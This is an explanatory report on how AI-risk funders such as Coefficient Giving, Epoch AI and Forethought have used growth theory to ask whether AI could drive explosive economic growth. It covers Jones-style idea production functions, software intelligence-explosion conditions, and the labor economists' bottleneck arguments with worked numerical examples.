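# Growth Models, Labor Economics and Economic Skeptics in AI Risk Philanthropy

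## The funders, their question and the kinds of economics that could answer it

Since about 2015, a small group of philanthropists has paid for research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the money goes to policy and to technical problems, such as how to keep AI systems under human control. Some has gone to economics, because the donors wanted to know how large a change AI could bring and how soon. Their main question was whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Economists have several ways to approach this question, and the work the donors funded relied heavily on one of them, the theory that growth comes from new ideas.

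### Who the funders are

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because it had served mainly one donor and now advises many. The couple's fortune still supplied most of the $7 billion it had given away by September 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

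Open Philanthropy supports about a dozen causes, including AI, global health and farm animal welfare. It is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Rough estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, put its AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million, compared with about $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, the next largest. Because so much of the money came from one funder, the way a few people at Open Philanthropy framed a question could affect what a whole field studied.

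In *Navigating Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving's staff are concerned about misuse (someone uses AI to do great harm), accidents, loss of control over the AI systems themselves, and social change so drastic that it could endanger civilization. They do not name unemployment or falling wages, though "drastic societal change" could include both.

Epoch AI is one of two research groups that matter for the economics. It started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it is now a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI, tests new systems and models AI's effect on the economy. Coefficient Giving is by far its largest disclosed donor, with grants totaling about $48 million between June 2022 and October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch takes no position on AI policy.

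Forethought, a smaller nonprofit in Oxford, studies how society might get through a transition to AI far more capable than people. Private individuals fund it, according to its *About us* page. Its link to Coefficient Giving is looser than Epoch's, but Coefficient Giving evaluated and endorsed it and recommends it to other donors, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). The organizations are also linked through Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on growth, now works at Forethought and sits on Epoch's board.

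### Why a risk funder asked about growth

The interest in growth follows from how the organization compares causes. One of Coefficient Giving's (2025) criteria is importance, meaning how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. One can count malaria deaths, but a technology that does not exist yet has no effects to count. Holden Karnofsky (2016), who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, therefore turned to history in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking which past developments had mattered most and whether AI could match them. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy came to use the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least that large.

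Karnofsky also wrote a more detailed definition, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- They could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

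People who encountered the term "transformative AI" still tended to imagine something too small. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To correct it, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The chart shows a much larger change after the first industrial revolution than from the Black Death or the two world wars.

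In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive. Growth in gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) rose about tenfold over the Industrial Revolution, from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. Another tenfold rise, from the recent 2 to 3 percent, would bring growth to 20 to 30 percent a year. Cotra counted AI as transformative if it would cause growth that fast once people used it wherever it was profitable. The draft, which did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, put the probability of such AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100.

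The new definition narrowed the subject. Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages falls within labor economics, and the one about surveillance and weapons raises mostly political questions. Growth theorists study growth in GWP. A funder who measures AI's impact by growth will naturally use a growth model to check the result, which probably explains part of the lean toward such models.

An 80 percent probability for something unprecedented is open to doubt, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) addressed one reason for that doubt. It argued that if economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100, transformative AI in Cotra's sense could not arrive before then. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the world economy would double every two to three years, compared with every 20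 to 30 now. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a companion piece for general readers, gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would take seven years at ten times the speed.

Davidson concluded that economics did not rule out explosive growth, because standard growth models often produce it once AI can replace human workers. He gave it a probability of at least 10 percent by 2100. He also gave a probability of at least 25 percent to a slowdown in which the world economy would double only about every 50 years.

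To find out whether economics rules something out, rather than what economists expect, Davidson mostly needed a respectable model and assumptions that nobody could dismiss out of hand. A careful measurement of software's effect on wages in 2021 would have helped little, because it could neither confirm nor rule out an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. The question also suited a funder willing to act on modest odds. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described the early case for AI safety to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

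Davidson noted that explosive growth would not necessarily be good or bad for people; it indicates how much would change and how quickly. Forethought's *Donate* connects growth to danger more directly, arguing that explosive growth would bring many hard problems at once, including new weapons of mass destruction and the control of automated armies. But the growth rate does not capture everything a risk funder cares about. Even in an economy growing at 3 percent, an AI system could help someone build a weapon or help a government watch its citizens.

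### The terms economists use

GWP equals the number of people in the world times their average income. A world of 8 billion people with an average income of $10,000 would have a GWP of $80 trillion. That GWP could double if either the population or the average income doubled, and in the past both have contributed to growth.

A production function is an equation that turns inputs into output. The inputs are usually labor (workers), capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and technology. A common form is

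Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K capital, L labor and A the level of technology. Take an economy with 100 workers, 100 machines and A equal to 1. It produces 100 units. A second hundred machines raises output to 123, and a third hundred to only 139, because the same workers have more and more machines to attend to. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. If the number of workers doubles along with the machines, output doubles too.

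A stands for total factor productivity, or TFP, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they work out how much output growth labor and capital account for and attribute the rest to TFP. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year when capital grows by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percentage points of output growth and labor for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points, so TFP growth is the remaining 1.4 points.

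If markets are competitive, the exponents also show how income is divided. Workers in this economy earn 70 of every 100 units of income (the labor share), and the owners of machines earn 30 (the capital share). These shares never change in this equation, however many machines there are, so the equation is a poor tool for thinking about automation.

What is missing is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can take the place of another. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms respond by using about 5 percent more machines per worker; with an elasticity of 2, about 20 percent more. The equation above has an elasticity of exactly 1. A more general one allows any value:

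Y = (0.3 × K^r + 0.7 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

The table shows what 100 workers produce with more and more machines, holding technology fixed.

| Elasticity | 100 machines | 200 machines | 10,000 machines | 1,000,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 118 | 142 | 143 |
| 1 | 100 | 123 | 398 | 1,585 |
| 2 | 100 | 126 | 1,369 | 94,249 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never gets past 143, because workers are scarce and machines cannot replace them. With an elasticity of 2, output eventually rises almost in proportion to the number of machines, so an economy that keeps reinvesting can keep growing without any new technology. This is why Davidson notes that many models of fast AI-driven growth need an elasticity above 1. At 200 machines, though, output differs by only a few units across the rows. Someone who had seen only small changes in the mix of machines and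 workers would struggle to tell the three economies apart, and would have little basis for predicting output at a million machines.

The elasticity also determines how income is divided. At 10,000 machines, workers receive more than 99 percent of it if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 19 percent if it is 2. Even in the second case, their total pay rises from 70 units to about 259 because the economy has grown so much. Many labor economists find that result too optimistic and prefer models in which machines take over particular tasks and wages can fall outright.

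### Four kinds of economics

Idea-based growth theory starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. More researchers find more ideas, and ideas raise everyone's output. Economists such as Michael Kremer and Chad Jones have used this theory to explain growth over very long periods, and the data in Davidson's report go back to 10,000 BCE. In these models, AI is a new supply of researchers. But most of the long-range forecasts Davidson examined simply assumed a steady rate of technological progress. Davidson also acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth explain the Industrial Revolution by a one-time change in the structure of the economy. Those explanations give less reason to expect another acceleration.

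Labor economists study wages, employment and inequality. They ask which tasks AI takes from which workers, and whether new tasks appear for those workers to move into. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built much of the theory, and David Autor is among those who have tied it to data on occupations and local job markets. The evidence usually covers a few years or a few decades, and most of it concerns technologies already in use.

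Institutional economists study the rules and the distribution of power under which an economy operates. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how institutions form and why they make some countries rich. Their histories cover centuries, but when they turn to AI they ask about present choices, such as who decides what the technology is for and who collects the gains. Of the three fields described so far, this one comes closest to some of the funders' worries. Forethought researches how a small group might use AI to seize power, a problem that institutional economists would recognize.

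The skeptical estimates are more a set of results than a field. Acemoglu used evidence on how much AI helps with particular tasks, and those tasks' share of the economy, to estimate a TFP gain of less than 1 percent over ten years. William Nordhaus, best known for the economics of climate change, looked instead for signs in economic data that growth was about to speed up.

Some economists work in more than one of these four groups, and they don't divide into one camp inside AI risk philanthropy and another outside it. Acemoglu works in three of the four. Nordhaus counts as a skeptic because of those tests, yet Davidson cites him for a model in which growth rises sharply once machines can replace workers. Anton Korinek, who studies both growth and labor markets under advanced AI, reviewed drafts of the 2021 report.

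Some of the apparent disagreement also arises because the forecasts cover different periods. A productivity gain of less than 1 percent over ten years and a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100 can both be correct, since the first concerns AI that automates a small part of the economy and the second concerns AI that automates nearly all of it. But the forecasts have become harder to reconcile this way. In 2021 Davidson was writing about the rest of the century, while Forethought's staff now write that changes that sound like science fiction may arrive this decade. That overlaps with much of the period Acemoglu's estimate covers. If such changes do arrive this decade, his estimate, which assumes that AI affects a small share of tasks, will turn out far too low.

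## How automating the production of ideas could accelerate growth

In 1990 Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the fact that people can share ideas without using them up. Davidson explains that when an economy doubles its machines and workers, the new factories can reuse existing designs. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

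An economy with increasing returns can grow faster and faster if its inputs grow when output grows. Economists call such inputs accumulable. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can afford to build more of them. Human workers were accumulable for most of history, when more food meant more surviving children, but in rich countries they no longer are. The case for explosive growth rests largely on the idea that AI could make labor accumulable again.

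### Jones's equation and steady growth

To describe how fast technology improves, economists use an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new knowledge. Chad Jones published the version behind most of the current work on AI in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, S is research effort (for example, the number of researchers) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if new ideas are harder to find because the easy ones have mostly gone.

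Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

Jones took φ to be less than 1, so growth slows as technology advances unless research effort increases. Suppose effort grows by n percent a year. The top of the fraction then grows by λ × n percent and the bottom by (1−φ) × g percent. Growth is steady when these two rates are equal, which gives

g = λn / (1−φ)

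In models that economists call semi-endogenous, lasting growth requires a research effort that keeps growing. A constant number of researchers, however large, keeps making discoveries, but each year's discoveries add a smaller percentage to what people already know.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors estimated the ratio λ/(1−φ) at about 0.32 for total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States. At this ratio, TFP grows by about 1.3 percent a year if research effort grows by 4 percent, but by only about 0.3 percent if effort grows by 1 percent. Once technology has doubled, the country needs nearly nine times as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

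This fits the twentieth century well, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and income per person grew at a roughly constant rate. It also gives a gloomy forecast, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, and growth in the number of researchers will probably slow with it.

### When machines can do all the work

If AI systems and robots could do every job, in factories and in laboratories, for less than a human wage, firms could add workers by building machines. Output Y would then be proportional to the number of machines K, so Y = A × K, where A is output per machine. If the economy reinvested a fixed share s of its output, the stock of machines would grow at a rate of s × A. Growth would be exponential even without new ideas.

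But some of these machines do research, so S rises along with K. Better technology makes the machines multiply faster, so research effort grows faster and technology improves faster still. In Jones's formula, n now depends on A rather than on how many children people have, and it keeps rising.

Growth can accelerate under this process even as ideas get harder to find, as a worked example shows. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, the ratio is one third, close to the estimate for the United States. The example assumes that the stock of machines initially grows by 10 percent a year and that machines do not wear out. Once the process settles down, technology improves a quarter as fast as the stock of machines grows. The stock's growth rate reaches 20 percent after 20 years, 40 percent after another 10 and 80 percent after another 5. Output growth passes 30 percent after about 23 years. A more negative φ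 would slow this acceleration but not prevent it.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find the same acceleration no matter how steeply ideas get harder to find. This is called hyperbolic growth, and in the equations it makes output infinite at a finite date, 40 years from the start in the example. That will not happen in reality. Davidson responds that every growth model works only within limits, and that this one could still be informative until the economy gets near them.

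The example assumes that doubling the machines doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that a weaker assumption will do. Let output be A × K^b, where b can be less than 1. When the machines double, research effort doubles too, and by Jones's formula technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25 percent. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2^b × 1.25. Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, which requires

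b + λ/(1−φ) > 1

With a ratio of 0.32, any b above 0.68 is enough. The usual reason to expect b to be below 1 is that the supply of land and minerals is fixed. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent, which suggests a b of about 0.95.

The same condition shows why automating research alone might raise long-run growth only slightly. If machines do all the research but factories still need human workers, b stays near today's 0.3 and the sum is only 0.62. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run technology growth would then rise from about a third of the rate of population growth to about half of it. A burst of progress could come first, however. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers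 in the world today.

If production is automated too, the result hardly depends on Jones's theory of ideas. Some economists hold that technology can improve only at a limited rate, however many researchers there are. One argument for this is that an inventor earns money from a new process only until someone else invents a better one. If inventions came very quickly, few would pay for themselves, and firms would invest less in research. Under such a theory, automating research might not speed up technology at all. But if machines also replaced workers in production, the stock of machines would still grow at a rate of s × A, which would rise as A improved.

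Erdil and Besiroglu go further and hold technology constant. They calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, which would require a saving rate of about 20 percent, not unusual for a rich country. The $15,000 figure is the weak point because it relies on a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and assumes that AI software could do a worker's job with the same amount.

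### Davidson's argument from history

Davidson began with two records of economic growth that lead to different forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Growth in gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Extending the American record gives 2 percent growth in 2100, while extending the world record gives 30 percent within decades.

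In 2020, David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used data on gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE to fit a growth model with increasing returns. The model's median forecast for the first year of growth above 30 percent was 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065, and the fitted curve reached infinity in 2047.

Davidson did not accept these dates because models fitted to such long records typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7 percent a year, twice the actual rate. When he built a version that started from actual recent growth, it predicted explosive growth about 40 years later.

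He then asked why growth had accelerated and why it stopped. In the idea-based account, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Michael Kremer found some support for this in 1993 by comparing five regions that had lost contact with one another by about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by population at the time they were cut off. Chance would produce a perfect match once in 120 tries. But there were only five regions, and they differed in much besides population, so the result is suggestive at best.

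From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer led to more people, which ended the feedback loop. Davidson considered whether acceleration stopped because ideas had become too hard to find. He thought this less likely because, in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as quickly as they did.

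For the period since then, Davidson gave about 75 percent credence to semi-endogenous models like Jones's. He preferred them partly because most other explanations of steady growth work only if some parameter happens to have exactly the right value. Otherwise, growth explodes or dies away. Semi-endogenous models require only a steadily growing population. They also imply that growth will slow during this century, which is why Davidson took stagnation seriously in the same report.

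The last step adds AI that can replace human workers. Output can then create more labor, as it did before 1880, and the old feedback loop returns with machines in place of people. Davidson put the chance that such AI would bring explosive growth at more than one third, after allowing for objections such as regulation and scarce materials. He put the chance of developing it in time at more than 30 percent. Multiplying these lower bounds gives his headline figure, a more than 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. An appendix to his report gives his actual estimate as about 30 percent.

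The historical part of this argument is the weakest. If the industrial revolution was a single step up in growth, as most research on very long-run growth holds, there may never have been a general tendency to accelerate. Roodman's results give this view some support, since growth around the industrial revolution was faster than his model predicted. The ancient data cannot settle the question. Davidson's tests found acceleration before the industrial revolution, but a longer analysis by Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed Davidson's report, reached a different conclusion.

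Davidson replies that anyone who thinks growth rose in steps would have to explain why there can't be another one. That is fair, but it is only a reason to keep an open mind about the future, not to expect 30 percent growth in particular. The argument about machines that replace workers holds up better because it doesn't depend on the history. Its weakness is that economists have tested semi-endogenous models mainly on a period when labor could not be accumulated, so the models' success is weak evidence of what happens when it can.

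### When AI improves only its own software

Since 2021, attention has shifted to a smaller feedback loop that could start sooner. Robots that can do every job may be far off, but AI systems already help to write AI software. If they took over AI software research entirely, they could make themselves more efficient without new chips or factories.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the condition from Jones's equation. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S is therefore proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes

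dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). It rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1, which is the same as

λ/(1−φ) > 1

Bloom and his co-authors estimated this ratio at a third for the whole economy. At that value, a software loop would quickly peter out. For it to accelerate, research would have to improve AI software much more readily than it improves technology in general.

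If λ = 1 and the ratio is 1.2, the growth rate of software efficiency rises by about 12 percent each time efficiency doubles, so the next doubling comes sooner. If the ratio is 0.7 instead, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 26 percent. The table shows how long a given number of doublings takes if the first one takes a year.

| Doublings of efficiency | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
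| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 4.0 years | 5 years | 9.9 years |
| 10 | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |
| 20 | 8.3 years | 20 years | about 1,100 years |

Efficiency becomes infinite after a little over nine years if the ratio is 1.2, but progress nearly stops long before the twentieth doubling if the ratio is 0.7. The difference is modest at first, so someone watching the first two or three doublings could easily mistake one case for the other.

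Economists can estimate the ratio from Jones's formula for steady growth by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 5 for semiconductors, because chips improved five times as fast as the research workforce grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) compares the published figures for software. Ege Erdil and co-authors studied chess programs, Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision (software that interprets images), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both computer vision and language models.

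| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI software, four estimates pooled | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All of these are well above a third, so software does seem to be unusual. But only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) took a more optimistic view, arguing that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months. The evidence is strong enough to take this possibility seriously, but not to predict it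 with confidence.

### How newer models changed the condition

AI progress could accelerate even if the ratio for software is below 1, because AI can improve more than software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three loops, in which AI could write better software, design better chips, or help to build more chips. It estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production.

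*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes researchers in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors led the model economy to infinite growth within six years.

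In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a general rule that progress accelerates if a 1 percent improvement in technology makes progress more than 1 percent faster, adding up the effect through every loop. In the software model, the total is φ + λ. With λ = 1 and a ratio of 0.7, that comes to 0.57, so the other loops would have to contribute at least 0.43 for progress to accelerate.

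Extra loops make acceleration easier to achieve, but other recent work makes it harder by questioning whether more AI researchers are as good as better ones. Jones's equation measures research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo the best scientist in a field. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast human researchers do the tasks that AI cannot. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, which leaves less computing power for each.

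Capability and efficiency must therefore both improve fast enough, and each has its own ratio that must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates these ratios at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli points out that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need to run experiments and train new systems. A shortage of computing power for either could stop the loop even when both conditions hold.

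In Jones's equation, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and that only better tools can raise this limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they must try things, look at the results and try again.

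If the tools improve at least as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve too slowly for an explosion, growth rises to a higher rate and stays there. This limit may never have mattered much before, because the number of human researchers grew slowly, but it could matter a great deal when a company can add a million AI researchers by buying chips.

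Ord also notes that each new AI system takes time to design, train and test. If that takes at least a month, only a finite number of systems can be built in sequence before any given date, so capabilities stay finite however large each improvement is. They can become infinite by some date only if the time per generation shrinks toward zero. Ord shows that growth can still be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for example, the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage each year.

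The difference between these kinds of growth matters less to a funder than it sounds, because an economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year without approaching infinite output in a finite time. Ord's point is a stronger objection to forecasts that take a precise date from a hyperbolic curve.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers who use AI suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. So as of September 2026 the loop was too weak to accelerate by itself, but it was getting stronger. This is consistent with Tadepalli's result, which is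 about whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued.

### Why the key numbers are uncertain

In Tadepalli's simulations, the speed of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. No simulation produced an explosion when that speed was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85 percent did when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

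Researchers have mostly measured how much computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using a system after training, which may fall at a different rate. Tadepalli's main estimate of that cost comes from prices for a few openly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training.

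Research effort is just as hard to measure. Most estimates count people, and staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. But the companies also gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments. If that made effective research effort grow twice as fast as staff numbers, Tadepalli's efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.53, and the loop would gradually slow down. The 1.07 estimate is so close to the threshold that changing what counts as research can change the conclusion.

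Past growth rates identify the ratio λ/(1−φ), but not whether λ and 1−φ are both large or both small, so even a perfect measurement of the ratio would not determine the speed of an explosion. If the ratio is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 12 percent when λ = 1, but by only 6 percent when λ = 0.5.

All of this evidence also comes from research done by people, and AI researchers might waste less effort. Trammell and Korinek note that a company could copy its best system many times, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less talented people. One study they cite found that correcting for this raises the economy-wide ratio from a third to about three fifths. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when the extra agents stop helping. That would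 measure λ directly, at least for one kind of research.

AI companies have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Without these figures, outsiders have to infer the strength of the loop from staff counts, prices and what engineers say about their own productivity.

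These measurements would still not show how fast GWP will grow. AI could become very good at improving AI software while progressing much more slowly at most other work. Software progress would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model. Trammell and Korinek think faster research would probably have a larger effect, because it would lead sooner to machines that can replace workers in production. In the models they review, growth accelerates most reliably when machines can do this.

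## How tasks that resist automation hold growth back

Growth can keep accelerating if machines can do all the work, but if they can do only most of it, the tasks left to people may limit how fast the economy grows. Most economists who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth start from this argument. How much they differ from the funders' researchers depends on how much the remaining tasks limit output and how fast machines take them over.

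### Why the fastest-improving industries shrink

In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Benjamin Jones uses this example in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report, to explain why spectacular progress in one industry can have so little effect on the whole economy. Farming has fallen from about half of output to a couple of percent. Corn became very cheap, and people did not want to eat enough extra to make up for the lower price.

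Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Suppose people spend half their money on food and half on nursing, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If farming improves while nursing does not, and food becomes ten times cheaper relative to nursing, people buy only about three times as much food relative to nursing, so food's share of spending falls from 50 to 24 percent. If food becomes a hundred times cheaper, its share falls to 9 percent and nursing takes up the other 91 percent. A further 10 percent improvement in farming then adds less than 1 percent to output, compared with about 5 percent at the start.

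Computing has followed the same course. Jones notes that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year, while U.S. productivity growth has if anything slowed. The share of business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now everywhere (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*).

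Benjamin Jones adds that having more machines does not always help, even when they need no people to run them. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but doubling the number of them in a city does not get anyone to work sooner, and it may make traffic worse. Faster travel would require a person or an AI to invent a faster vehicle.

### What happens if machines take over half the tasks

Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, each with an output X. A standard equation for total output is

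Y = (average of X^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so X^r falls toward zero as X grows. A task that machines do infinitely well no longer limits output, but it cannot make up for the others either. If half the tasks become infinitely productive and the rest stay at their original level of 1, output becomes

Y = (1/2)^(1/r) = (1/2)^(σ/(σ−1))

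With σ = 1/2, output would double if the machines were infinitely productive. It would still rise by a factor of 1.8 even if the machines were only ten times as productive as the workers they replaced, and by 1.98 if they were a hundred times as productive.

In this calculation, the replaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers and total output doubles again. The table shows both cases and a more extreme one in which people do only a tenth of the tasks.

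| Elasticity | Half automated, freed workers idle | Half automated, freed workers move | 90 percent automated, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1/3 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 18 times |

Benjamin Jones and Davidson got very different answers to this problem when they discussed the 2021 report. Jones wrote that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that it would rise fourfold, using an elasticity of 2/3. Jones didn't give the value he used for "the usual bottleneck parameter", but his answer fits an elasticity of about 0.37 if the workers freed by automation stay idle. No elasticity gives 50 percent if those workers find other jobs, because their move alone would double output.

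Chad Jones has since given a still lower estimate, that replacing half of the economy's inputs would raise output by 19 percent. The estimate appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published his article. The formula gives this result if the elasticity is 0.2 and the freed workers stay idle.

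Published estimates measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that favors 0.3 and individual studies that found between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a different review that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that all such estimates are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms hand some tasks over to machines, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are. This is a good reason to think that Davidson's 2/3 is too high, though it does not show how much lower the true value is.

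### Why steady automation can mean steady growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones used a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) to explain why more than a century of automation has not sped up growth. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the number of human tasks halves about every 35 years. If the elasticity is 1/2 and the economy keeps building enough machines, each halving multiplies output by four. That amounts to growth of 4 percent a year, and the rate stays the same whether people do half of all tasks or one in a hundred.

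Workers' share of income can stay stable too. As machines take over more tasks, their owners' share rises, but what the machines produce keeps getting cheaper, which lowers that share. The model therefore accounts for both steady growth and a fairly steady division of income, which would otherwise be hard to reconcile with automation.

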